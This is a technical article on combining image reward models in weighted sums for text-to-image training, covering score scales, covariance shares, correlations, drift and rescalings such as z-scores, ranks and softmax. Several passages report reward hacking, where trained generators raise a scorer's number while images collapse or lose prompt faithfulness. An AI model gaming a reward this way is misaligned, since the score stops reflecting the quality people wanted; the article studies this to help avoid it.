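# Combining image reward models in a weighted sum: scale, normalization and the trade-off between prompt faithfulness and aesthetics

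## Image scorers and how they are used as rewards

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. To improve these pictures, developers have to judge many thousands of them, and human judges are too slow and expensive for that, so developers use scorers. A scorer, or reward model, is a program that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns one number meant to represent the image's quality or how much people would like it.

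No single scorer covers everything people care about, so developers often combine several in a weighted sum: they multiply each score by a fixed number, the weight, and add the results. For an image $x$, a prompt $p$ and scorers $s_1$ to $s_K$, the combined reward is

$$R(x,p) = w_1 s_1(x,p) + w_2 s_2(x,p) + \dots + w_K s_K(x,p).$$

Combining image reward models is appealing largely because it might improve both prompt faithfulness and aesthetics. Prompt faithfulness is how fully and correctly an image shows what the prompt asks for. Aesthetics is how attractive the image looks, whether or not it matches the prompt. Given the prompt "a deer and two oranges", a beautifully lit picture of a deer with one orange does well on aesthetics but falls short on faithfulness, while a dull snapshot of a deer with two oranges does the opposite.

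### From noise to a scored image

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models or flow models. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes a diffusion model as starting from pure random noise and applying a learned denoising function repeatedly, often about 50 times, until a clean image remains. The function takes the prompt as input at every step. It is a neural network that developers train by adding noise to real images and having it predict the added noise. A flow model works similarly, but its network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image should change. In both cases, different starting noise gives a different image, so a developer can generate as many candidates from one prompt as they choose.

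The simplest use of a score is to pick the best of $n$ images generated for a prompt. This leaves the image generator unchanged and depends only on the order of the scores. For example, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, generated 16, 64 or 256 images per prompt and kept the one with the highest score.

A second method changes the model by backpropagation. If the scorer is differentiable, the training software can compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, then carry this gradient back through the denoising steps to the model's parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, observed that in a run of 40 steps the final quality of an image becomes recognizable only after about step 30. Their algorithm, ReFL, therefore stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image from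 there, scores the prediction and backpropagates through that one step. Clark and colleagues backpropagated through the whole chain, but found that using only the last step or steps worked better. On one aesthetic score, their method was over 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning baseline.

Reinforcement learning, the third use, needs no derivatives from the scorer. Its most common form for images descends from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method first developed for language models. The model generates a group of $G$ images for the same prompt, and the scorer gives them rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. Each image then receives an advantage:

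$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes the steps that led to an image more probable if the image has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. Flow models have no such probabilities to adjust, because their usual sampler is deterministic once the noise is drawn. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) says that Flow-GRPO solves this by making the sampler random.

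DiffusionNFT, the algorithm Ban and colleagues use, instead adds noise to the finished images and builds two velocity predictions for each. One is shifted from the old model's prediction toward the current model's, and the other is shifted in the opposite direction. The loss fits both to the correct velocity. The first prediction gets a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the image's reward relative to its group, and the second gets the remaining weight. This moves the model toward its better images and away from its worse ones.

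With a single scorer, the units of the reward don't affect GRPO's advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Rewards of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 give advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 20, 22 and 24. In a weighted sum, units matter if the scores are added before this division, because a scorer whose scores vary widely then outweighs one whose scores barely vary.

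### The common scorers

Four of the scorers below build on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images to turn images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a text that fit together get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between the embeddings measures the fit.

The LAION aesthetic predictor, from the non-profit that publishes the LAION image datasets, uses only the image half of CLIP. It does not receive the prompt, so it cannot measure faithfulness. It was trained on human ratings of single images. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, name AVA, a collection of rated photographs, and Simulacra, which holds ratings of generated images. Clark and colleagues give the predictor's scale as 1 to 10. In a version of the code for Flow-GRPO, *aesthetic scorer*, five linear layers reduce the 768 numbers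 of the image embedding to one. The layers have nothing nonlinear between them, so at scoring time they are equivalent to a single linear formula, and its output is not limited to the 1-to-10 scale.

CLIPScore uses CLIP's image and text encoders to measure how well an image and a text fit, with no training on human preferences. Hessel and colleagues proposed it in *CLIPScore* (2021) for judging image captions. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as 2.5 times the cosine between the two embeddings, with negative cosines set to zero, so scores range from 0 to 2.5. Many papers on image generation report the plain cosine under a similar name, so their numbers are smaller by a factor of 2.5.

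The remaining scorers learned from comparisons. People chose the best of two or more images for the same prompt, and the developers trained a network to give that image the higher score. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues collected about 137,000 comparisons from trained annotators, on prompts written by real users. The network is a variant of BLIP, another image-and-text model, and takes the prompt as input. Its output has no upper or lower limit, but the code in Xu (2023), in *ImageReward.py*, standardizes it by subtracting a stored mean of 0.167 and dividing by a stored standard deviation of 1.033. According to the documentation of THUDM's *image-reward 1.5*, the scorer's software package, the scores roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the two constants are the same for every prompt and every generator, they do not guarantee a spread of 1 among the images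 that a particular model makes for a particular prompt.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore. They built a web application where people generated images for their own purposes and chose between them, then fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 583,747 of these choices. The score is the dot product of the prompt and image embeddings, multiplied by a learned constant $T$, CLIP's temperature, which is close to 100. Some code omits $T$, so the literature reports PickScores near both 22 and 0.2 for images of similar quality.

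HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) has almost the same design. Wu and colleagues collected 798,090 choices from hired annotators with no special training in art, over images from several generators and some real photographs. They fine-tuned CLIP on 645,090 of these choices and kept the rest for testing. They report the cosine times 100, while other authors leave out the multiplication. HPSv2.1 is a later release with the same kind of output, and several training systems use it as their reward. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) changed the design more in *HPSv3*, replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that can process images, and training it on 1.17 million comparisons. The network takes the prompt into account and predicts a mean and an uncertainty for each score, and the score is unbounded.

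PickScore's training objective uses the logistic function to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. On the scale with $T$, a lead of 1 means a predicted probability of about 73% that people will choose the leading image. Without $T$, a lead of 0.01 means the same thing. ImageReward's objective has the same form, and its stored constants barely change the unit. Even on the scorers' native scales, though, equal leads need not mean equal differences in quality, because the units are based on different annotators and different images.

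### Typical values and a first comparison

The table collects reported values. Some rows draw on *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), which lists HPSv2 scores for individual images.

| Scorer | Takes the prompt? | Possible range | Reported values | Lowest to highest | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | no | nominally 1 to 10 | 7.4 | – | one model after reinforcement learning (Clark and colleagues) |
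| CLIP cosine | yes | −1 to 1 | 0.204 to 0.276 | 0.072 | averages of six generators (Xu and colleagues) |
| CLIPScore | yes | 0 to 2.5 | 0.51 to 0.69 | 0.18 | the same averages, times 2.5 |
| ImageReward | yes | unlimited | −1.24 to 0.26 | 1.50 | averages of six generators (Xu and colleagues) |
| PickScore without $T$ | yes | −1 to 1 | 0.207 to 0.236 | 0.029 | one image, five prompts (Kim and colleagues) |
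| PickScore with $T$ | yes | about −100 to 100 | about 20.7 to 23.6 | about 2.9 | the same scores, times 100 |
| HPSv2 as a cosine | yes | −1 to 1 | 0.227 to 0.336 | 0.109 | eight images, four prompts (Hong and colleagues) |
| HPSv2 times 100 | yes | −100 to 100 | 23.1 to 28.2 | 5.2 | averages of twenty generators in four styles (Wu and colleagues) |
| HPSv3 | yes | unlimited | 9.87 to 11.79 | 1.92 | one generator's averages on eleven subjects (Ma and colleagues) |

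These spans are only a rough guide. Training depends on the spread of scores among images that one model makes for one prompt, and none of the rows gives that directly. Averages hide most of the variation. Wu and colleagues report standard deviations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for their HPSv2 results, but these describe averages over 80 prompts each. If the prompts are independent, scores for single images would vary about nine times as much, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.6 points, and part of that would still come from differences between prompts.

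In an appendix table, Kim and colleagues use ImageReward and PickScore to score one image against five prompts, including "a deer", "a deer and an orange" and "a deer-like orange". ImageReward ranged from −0.028 to 1.750 and PickScore, without $T$, from 0.207 to 0.236, so ImageReward's range was about 61 times as wide. For another image and the same prompts, the ratio was about 250, although rounding makes that figure imprecise. If PickScore is multiplied by 100, its range for the first image becomes 2.9, wider than ImageReward's 1.78. These examples show the mismatch in units, but they don't measure it for selection or training, which compare different images for a fixed prompt rather than different prompts for a fixed image.

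The same paper includes two images made for the prompt "an apple and a deer", one labelled a good match by human annotators and the other a bad one. PickScore gave the good image 0.227 and the bad one 0.208. ImageReward ranked them in the wrong order, giving the good image 0.800 and the bad one 1.453. An equally weighted sum also ranks the bad image higher, at 1.661 to 1.027, because PickScore's margin of 0.019 in favour of the good image is much smaller than ImageReward's margin of 0.653 in favour of the bad one.

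### Faithfulness, aesthetics and reward hacking

The aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore each come close to measuring a single quality. The preference scorers mix aesthetics with prompt faithfulness, because the people who supplied the comparisons were already trading one against the other, so the weights in a sum that includes these scorers do not set the balance on their own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the two qualities can conflict, and the first rule in their instructions favours the image with more appeal and fidelity even when the other matches the prompt better. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often selects more pleasing images than plain CLIP, sometimes at the expense of the prompt. A developer who adds an aesthetic predictor to PickScore is therefore adding to a score that already reflects aesthetics a good deal.

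It is hard to say how much human preferences between images depend on looks alone. On the HPSv2 test set, the aesthetic predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input, agreed with human choices 76.8% of the time, ahead of ImageReward at 74.0%. Its agreement was 57.4% on ImageReward's own test set and no better than chance on PickScore's. The HPSv2 set compares images from very different generators, some of them plainly worse, so looks alone often predict which image people choose. Groups of images in training come from one generator, so the lower figures probably apply better to them.

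Several scorers are relatively weak at measuring prompt faithfulness. Kim and colleagues tested them on prompts that specify a number of objects, using human labels for whether each image matched the prompt. When comparing a matching image with a non-matching one for the same prompt, PickScore gave the matching image the higher score about 73% of the time, ImageReward 66% and CLIP 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

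Errors of this kind become more serious once a model trains on the score. In reward hacking, the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not improve, and often declines. When Clark and colleagues trained a model on the LAION aesthetic predictor, the images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one another, all with high scores. Hong and colleagues trained a model on HPSv2 and got vivid, over-saturated pictures whose objects matched the prompt less well than before. Social bias is another concern. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid (2026) links current image reward models to stereotypes and a loss of demographic diversity, and questions whether they reliably measure quality.

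Adding scorers helps only where their errors differ. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible defects, such as duplicated limbs or bent tennis rackets, and the other had none. ImageReward gave the clean image the higher score in 133 pairs, HPSv2 in 108 and the aesthetic predictor in 84, fewer than the 101 expected by chance. In a second pair from Kim and colleagues, for "a book and a teddy bear", CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore all scored the image that people had rejected above the one they had accepted, so no weighted sum of those four scores with positive weights would have ranked the accepted image first.

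## Why the stated weights differ from the weights that act

Selection and group-based training both use a combined reward only to compare images. A score's effect on the outcome therefore depends on how much it varies between images, not on how large it is.

Write $r_k$ for an image's score from scorer $k$ and $S = \sum_k w_k r_k$ for the weighted sum. Group-based training subtracts the group's mean, which gives, for image $i$,

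$$S_i - \bar S = \sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k).$$

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, write GRPO's advantage using each score minus its mean, so a constant added to every value of a score cancels out. CLIP-type scores consist mostly of such a constant. Among the trained models in *ReCAST* (2026), the lowest CLIPScore is 0.26, the lowest HPSv2 score 0.23 and the lowest PickScore 0.77. The part of a score that every image shares has no effect on any advantage, even for PickScore, which appears to be the largest term in a sum of the three. For the same reason, bringing scores to similar levels need not balance them. *AR-GRPO* (2025) multiplies each score by a fixed factor so that all lie roughly between 1 and 2, which evens out their levels but may leave their spreads very different.

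### The covariance share

The variance of the sum splits exactly into one part per score, because $\operatorname{Var}(S) = \sum_k \operatorname{Cov}(w_k r_k, S)$. Dividing by the total gives each score's covariance share:

$$c_k = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_k r_k,\, S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}, \qquad \sum_k c_k = 1.$$

The idea comes from psychometrics, where Stanley and Wang introduced it in 1968 to measure how much each part of a test influences the total, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, recount. If the scores are uncorrelated, the share depends only on the effective weight $w_k\sigma_k$, the stated weight times the standard deviation among the images compared:

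$$c_k = \frac{(w_k\sigma_k)^2}{\sum_j (w_j\sigma_j)^2}.$$

Suppose a developer adds ImageReward and HPSv2 with equal weights, and that among the images for one prompt ImageReward has a standard deviation of 1.0 and HPSv2, expressed as a cosine, has one of 0.02. These values are invented but plausible. Suppose also that the scores are independent and normally distributed. The ratio of effective weights is then 50 to 1 and the ratio of variances is 2,500 to 1, so ImageReward has a covariance share of 99.96%. The sum orders a random pair of images the same way as ImageReward 99.4% of the time and the same way as HPSv2 50.6% of the time, which is close to chance. Raising HPSv2's weight to 50 makes the effective weights equal, and the sum then orders 75% of pairs the same way as each scorer.

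The table shows a group of four images with exactly these standard deviations and no correlation between the scores.

| Image | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Sum, weights 1 and 1 | Advantage | Sum, weights 1 and 50 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.284 | 1.684 | 1.40 | 15.6 | 1.13 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.252 | 0.452 | 0.17 | 12.8 | −0.85 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.308 | 0.108 | −0.17 | 15.2 | 0.85 |
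| D | −1.4 | 0.276 | −1.124 | −1.40 | 12.4 | −1.13 |

With equal weights, the sum ranks the images in the same order as ImageReward, and the advantages are almost the same as those of ImageReward alone (1.40, 0.20, −0.20 and −1.40). Image C has the best HPSv2 score and image B the worst, yet training reinforces B and discourages C. With a weight of 50 on HPSv2, training reinforces C and discourages B instead.

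GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does not correct the imbalance, because it rescales every term by the same factor. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with four samples and three rewards. One reward has about nine times the spread of the others, and its variance alone makes up 91.1% of the variance of the total. Ban and colleagues say they normalize each image reward separately before adding so that no single component dominates.

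Whether the mismatch is a mistake depends on what the developer meant by the weights. Paruolo and colleagues point out that the ratio of two stated weights is an exchange rate, which sets how much of one score makes up for losing one unit of another. In the example, a gain of 0.02 in HPSv2 (one standard deviation) makes up for a loss of 0.02 in ImageReward (a fiftieth of a standard deviation). A developer who wanted that exchange rate has nothing to fix. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about correlation, which needs no correction if the weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards. This defence is usually weak for image scorers because their units largely depend on arbitrary coding choices, such as whether HPSv2 is multiplied by 100. It is stronger for ImageReward and PickScore with $T$, whose units both correspond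 to log-odds of a human choice.

### Which spread counts

In group-based training, only the spread among images for the same prompt matters. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this spread as extremely small for CLIP and HPSv2.1. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain cosine CLIPScore had a standard deviation of about 0.01 within a prompt's group, roughly a quarter of that over the whole batch. So only about a sixteenth of CLIPScore's variance in the batch comes from differences between images of the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which are removed by subtracting the group mean. A developer who estimates the spread from a whole batch or a published benchmark can therefore badly overestimate a score's effective weight.

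Some algorithms instead subtract a single average over all prompts. Differences between prompts then stay in the advantages, and the spread over the whole batch determines the covariance shares. Suppose score A has a standard deviation of 0.01 within prompts and 0.04 overall, while score B has 0.02 and 0.025. With equal weights, B has twice the effective weight of A under a group baseline, but A has 1.6 times the effective weight of B under a global one. Much of A's extra influence is noise, because an offset common to all images of a prompt does not change the expected policy gradient. In a finite batch, however, such an offset can give every image for an easy prompt a positive advantage.

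Differentiating the scorers changes the arithmetic again. The gradient of the sum is

$$\nabla S = \sum_k w_k \nabla r_k,$$

so a score's influence depends on the length and direction of $w_k\nabla r_k$, and its spread among generated images does not appear at all. Units still matter, because multiplying a score by 100 also multiplies its gradient by 100. But a scorer may give nearly the same number to every image a model makes for a prompt and still have a steep gradient, if the pixel changes that would raise the score are ones the model rarely makes by chance.

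### Spreads measured during image training

Lin and colleagues trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on the equally weighted sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. In their groups of 24 images, PickScore accounted for 53.6% of the variance of the three scores, CLIPScore for 30.4% and HPSv2 for 16.0%. The square roots of these shares give PickScore an effective weight about 1.3 times CLIPScore's and 1.8 times HPSv2's. This imbalance is much milder than 50 to 1 and shows that a sum of CLIP-type scores can be fairly well balanced without adjustment.

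Even so, CLIPScore ended below its starting value in all five of their standard runs with group advantages. In the run that used a variant of DiffusionNFT, it fell from 0.2886 to 0.2814. HPSv2 improved despite having the smallest share, so variance shares at the start do not predict which scores will rise. They don't account for how the scores move together or how easily the model can improve each one.

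Changing the weights changed the outcome. When Lin and colleagues weighted CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore 8:1:1, CLIPScore rose to 0.3019, and with CLIPScore as the only reward it rose to 0.3077. In both runs the other two scores stopped improving. Tripling the group size to 72 images, again with CLIPScore alone, raised it further, to 0.3249. The spreads of the scores help explain why the 8:1:1 weighting had such a large effect. CLIPScore had 80% of the stated weight, but it contributed about 97% of the variance if the initial spreads held and the scores were uncorrelated.

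By contrast, all three scores rose under the two methods that differentiated the full sum, CLIPScore by about 0.03 and HPSv2 and PickScore by 0.07 to 0.08 each. Lin and colleagues explain that a group advantage compresses the scores into one number per image, while the gradient contains a separate direction for each score. This explanation is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

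A second set of measurements comes from virtual try-on, the task of showing a person from one photograph in a garment from another. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) had a multimodal language model score each image from 0 to 1 on five axes, and trained on the plain average, rescaled to preserve the order within each group. One axis, source integrity, measures whether the person's face, hair and background stay unchanged. Its mean standard deviation within groups was 0.060 to 0.074, the smallest of the five in each of the three training periods they examined. The figure for garment transfer (the placement and shape of the garment) was 0.102 to 0.170. Although the stated weights were equal, source integrity therefore had the smallest effective weight in all three periods.

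Source integrity also improved least. On photographs where another person wears the garment, the trained model beat a model trained with a rubric-based reward by 0.6% on source integrity and by 2.3% to 4.3% on the other axes. Ikezogwo and colleagues attribute this to the small spread of the source integrity scores, since an axis with a small spread has less influence when the five scores are averaged before the division by the standard deviation. They also mention that source integrity started near its ceiling, which probably matters a good deal, judging by their numbers. The starting values in the table are the average scores near step 40, when training peaked, minus the reported gains.

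| Axis | Start | Near step 40 | Gain | Gain as a share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garment transfer | 0.771 | 0.881 | 0.110 | 48% |
| Attribute preservation | 0.806 | 0.896 | 0.090 | 46% |
| Realism | 0.719 | 0.806 | 0.087 | 31% |
| Source integrity | 0.918 | 0.940 | 0.022 | 27% |
| Lighting | 0.758 | 0.794 | 0.036 | 15% |

Source integrity improved more than lighting and nearly as much as realism, relative to how much each could still improve, even though the other two had wider spreads. Its narrow spread probably limited its gain somewhat, but no run in the study equalized the spreads, and the ceiling could account for much of the difference.

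### Scorers that overlap or conflict

Equal spreads do not guarantee equal influence either, because scores are usually correlated. If every score has a standard deviation of 1, the covariance of score $k$ with the sum is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_k, S) = w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk},$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between scores $j$ and $k$. Each score gains influence from the others it correlates with. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. All three have equal variance, and the only correlation is one of 0.7 between teaching and administration. The total then shares 66% of its variance with teaching and 23% with publications, a ratio of almost three to one.

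The same numbers describe a sum of CLIPScore and two scorers that both respond strongly to how attractive an image looks. Suppose each of those two scores is a common trait $t$ plus an error of its own. Adding them gives

$$S = r_{\text{CLIP}} + 2t + e_1 + e_2,$$

so the trait enters with weight 2, although no one wrote a 2 anywhere. With a correlation of 0.7, the trait supplies 64% of the variance of $S$, CLIPScore 23% and the two errors the remaining 14%. This is the double counting of a shared trait, and adding an aesthetic predictor to a preference scorer risks it. It has a benefit, however: if the errors are independent, two scorers measure the trait more reliably than one. Halving both weights keeps that benefit and returns the trait's weight to 1.

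Unequal correlations also distort unequal weights. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, simulated five standardized indicators, giving three a weight of 1 and two a weight of 2. Each indicator with a weight of 2 should share four times as much variance with the total as each with a weight of 1. This held when the indicators were all about equally correlated, but failed when the correlations varied widely.

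In practice the effect can be large. Olaleye and colleagues trained a language model to call software tools, using up to four rewards. After standardization, correlations between rewards accounted for 34% of the sum's variance with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. These correlations were largely built into the rewards, since the model received nothing for format or length unless it had some success on accuracy, so the figures should not be carried over to image scorers. For groups of images, the relevant correlations are again those among images generated from the same prompt.

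Negative correlations have a stranger effect. Paruolo and colleagues note that a covariance share can be negative, and for two scores this happens to score 2 when

$$\rho < -\frac{w_2\sigma_2}{w_1\sigma_1}.$$

An aesthetic score with an effective weight of 1 and a faithfulness score with an effective weight of 0.5 might have a correlation of −0.8 if the model makes its prettiest images by leaving objects out. The aesthetic score's share would then be 133% and the faithfulness score's would be −33%. Images with a higher total would tend to have lower faithfulness scores, even though faithfulness has a positive weight, so training on the total could lower faithfulness. A similar effect may explain the falling CLIPScore in Lin and colleagues' runs, but they do not report the correlations needed to check this.

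### Drift during training

Spreads change as the model improves, so effective weights change even when the stated weights are fixed. In the try-on study, the spread of garment transfer varied by a factor of 1.7 between training periods. The change can be larger for a pass-or-fail score. If a fraction $p$ of the images pass, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.50 when half of them pass, 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. Compared with an equally weighted score whose standard deviation stays at 0.25, the pass-or-fail score has twice the effective weight when half the images pass and 0.4 times as much when 99% pass.

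This fading is partly sensible, because a test that nearly every image passes provides little further training signal, and the spread of its scores grows again if the model starts failing it. But if a faithfulness check saturates while an aesthetic score can keep rising, the aesthetic score increasingly drives training, perhaps at the stage when further gains are most likely to be reward hacking.

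Equalizing the spreads produces the opposite problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation enlarges whatever small differences remain. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models, observes that a reward close to its upper limit can keep substantial influence as long as it still varies within groups. A nearly mastered goal can therefore count as much as one the model has barely begun to learn.

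### What no choice of weights can select

Adding scores also discards information about which scores were high. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a method that trains image captioners. If the rewards are summed before normalization and the other outputs in the group stay fixed, an output's advantage depends only on its total reward. With equal weights, an output that scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on aesthetics gets the same advantage as one that scores 0 and 1.

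Geometrically, all outputs with the same total lie on a straight line, or on a plane if there are three scores. Choosing the best output means moving this line outward until it touches the last available point. The weights set the slope of the line but can't bend it, and this rules out some choices altogether. Consider three images for one prompt:

| Image | Faithfulness | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
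| Plain but exact | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Beautiful but wrong | 0.10 | 0.90 |

All three images are on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no score can rise without another falling. If faithfulness has weight $w$ and aesthetics $1-w$, the balanced image totals 0.45 for every $w$. The exact image totals $0.1 + 0.8w$ and the beautiful one $0.9 - 0.8w$. The larger of these is never below 0.5, so no weights make the balanced image the best. Its point on the front lies below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum cannot select such a point.

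Rescaling the scores by constants does not help, because it only changes the weights. A nonlinear rule can work. For instance, ranking the images by their lower score puts the balanced image first, with 0.45 against 0.10 for the others. Paruolo and colleagues call the underlying property compensation, meaning that in a linear sum, strength in one respect makes up for weakness in another, however severe.

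If the balanced image scored 0.55 on both, it would lie above the line and rank first for any $w$ between about 0.44 and 0.56. How much the limit matters therefore depends on the shape of the front, which can vary by prompt.

Average scores can hide the problem. A model that makes the exact image half the time and the beautiful one the other half averages 0.50 on both scores, which beats the balanced image's 0.45, but every image it makes fails badly in one respect. The choice is also unstable, because the exact image has the highest total when $w$ is just above 0.5 and the beautiful one does when $w$ is just below it. Real training usually stops well short of such extremes, so a trained model may still produce something in between, but the result then depends on when training stops as well as on the weights.

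## What z-scores, ranks and other rescalings do to the sum

Developers who want their weights to have the intended effect usually rescale the scores before adding them. The choice of rescaling can decide which image comes first. Consider a new group of four images for one prompt, again called A to D, with invented scores:

| Image | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.284 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.270 |
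| C | 0.8 | 0.310 |
| D | −1.1 | 0.280 |

ImageReward scores D far below the others, and HPSv2 scores C well above the others. With ImageReward's weight fixed at 1, the order is A, B, C, D when HPSv2's weight is below 5. C passes B above 5 and also passes A above about 19. Subtracting one constant from a model's scores and dividing by another only changes that model's weight in the sum, so each rescaling of this kind is equivalent to choosing an HPSv2 weight.

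### Rescalings that keep the relative gaps

The simplest method multiplies each score by a fixed constant. Reporting HPSv2 times 100, for example, gives it a weight of 100 and puts C first. Fixed constants preserve the relative gaps between images, and an image's rescaled score doesn't depend on the images around it. But someone has to choose the constants, which don't adapt if the spreads change during training.

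Min-max rescaling maps the lowest score in the group to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$r_i' = \frac{r_i - \min(r)}{\max(r) - \min(r)}.$$

In this example, min-max rescaling amounts to an HPSv2 weight of 60, and C comes first. The gaps between images on each score keep their proportions, but their rescaled size depends on the highest and lowest values. If D's ImageReward were −3.0 instead of −1.1, A's rescaled lead over C on that score would shrink from 0.21 to 0.12, even though the original scores of A and C would be the same.

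A z-score subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so it depends on which images are used to compute them. A developer who uses dataset statistics computes both once over many prompts, which amounts to choosing fixed constants. Suppose the standard deviations are 1.0 for ImageReward and 0.06 for HPSv2. The 0.06 is about four times HPSv2's spread within this group, the same ratio that Lin and colleagues found between CLIPScore's spread across a whole batch and its spread within a prompt's group. The weight of HPSv2 is then about 17, and A comes first.

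Batch statistics come from the images in the current training step, so they follow the model as it changes, but they still include differences between prompts. Group statistics use only the images for one prompt, and this variant is called per-reward normalization. The group standard deviations here are 0.94 and 0.0148, which gives HPSv2 a weight of 64 and puts C first. A common hybrid subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found this hybrid more robust when training language models to reason.

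Group z-scores discard the absolute size of the differences between rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups with rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.45, 0.5, 0.55. Both get the same advantages, although the quality gap in the first is ten times as large. A small group also limits how high an image's z-score can be, however good the image is. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gives the maximum among $n$ values as $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.5 for four images. This limit holds for the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$. The group standard deviations in this example divide by $n$, which raises the limit to $\sqrt{n-1}$, or 1.73.

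Group statistics also make each image's result depend on the others. Removing D from the example cuts ImageReward's standard deviation from 0.94 to 0.21 and the weight of HPSv2 from 64 to 12, which moves A ahead of C. Although D comes last under every method in the table below, including it changes which of A and C training reinforces more. Min-max scaling has the same problem.

### Softmax, ranks and win rates

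Softmax turns the scores in a group into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax shares, but multiplying the scores does. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the HPSv2 cosines give shares between 0.246 and 0.256, while ImageReward's shares run from 0.04 to 0.41, so ImageReward determines the order. Multiplying the HPSv2 scores by 100 gives C an HPSv2 share of 0.88 and puts it first. Softmax limits how much a score can contribute, but the scorers' units still affect the result unless the developer sets a suitable temperature for each scorer.

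Rank normalization replaces each score by its position. With 4 points for the best image and 1 for the worst, A totals 7 points, C 6, B 4 and D 3. Ranks stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order, such as a logarithm or an exponential. They also limit the effect of outliers, since D gets the same last place whether it scores −1.1 or −300. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. On HPSv2, C leads A by 0.026 and A leads D by 0.004, but each lead counts as one place. Four nearly identical images therefore get ranks as far apart as four very different ones. Pass-or-fail scores also need a rule for ties, because breaking ties arbitrarily adds an order that isn't in the scores.

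Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, trained language models on ranks. If $\rho(i)$ is output $i$'s position, with 1 for the best, its advantage is

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho(i)-1)}{G-1}.$$

A group of four therefore gets 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of two outputs is more trustworthy than the size of the gap between their scores. A drawback, which they also derive, is that the variance of the gradient is $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$ times that of GRPO, or 1.7 times in the groups of eight they used. The increase comes from fixing the ends at 2 and −2, and dividing the ranks by their standard deviation would remove it.

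Pairwise win rates are closely related. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, give each image a reward equal to the share of the other images that it beats:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbf{1}(x_i \succ x_j).$$

Win rates based on a single score are just ranks rescaled to between 0 and 1. Wang, Li and colleagues instead use a model that looks at two images together. Its preferences can be circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, which no set of scores could reproduce. The method also needs many more evaluations, since 24 images form 276 pairs. Like ranks, win rates discard the margin of each win. Averaging predicted probabilities of winning would keep some of that information. Treating the gaps between ImageReward scores as log-odds gives A to D average probabilities of 0.70, 0.62, 0.57 and 0.11, which keep the top three close together while limiting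 D's influence.

The table gives the equally weighted sum after each rescaling. The batch row assumes the same standard deviations as the dataset row.

| Rescaling | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.11 | −0.82 | A, B, C, D |
| HPSv2 times 100 | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 26.9 | C, A, B, D |
| Min-max | 1.35 | 0.88 | 1.79 | 0.25 | C, A, B, D |
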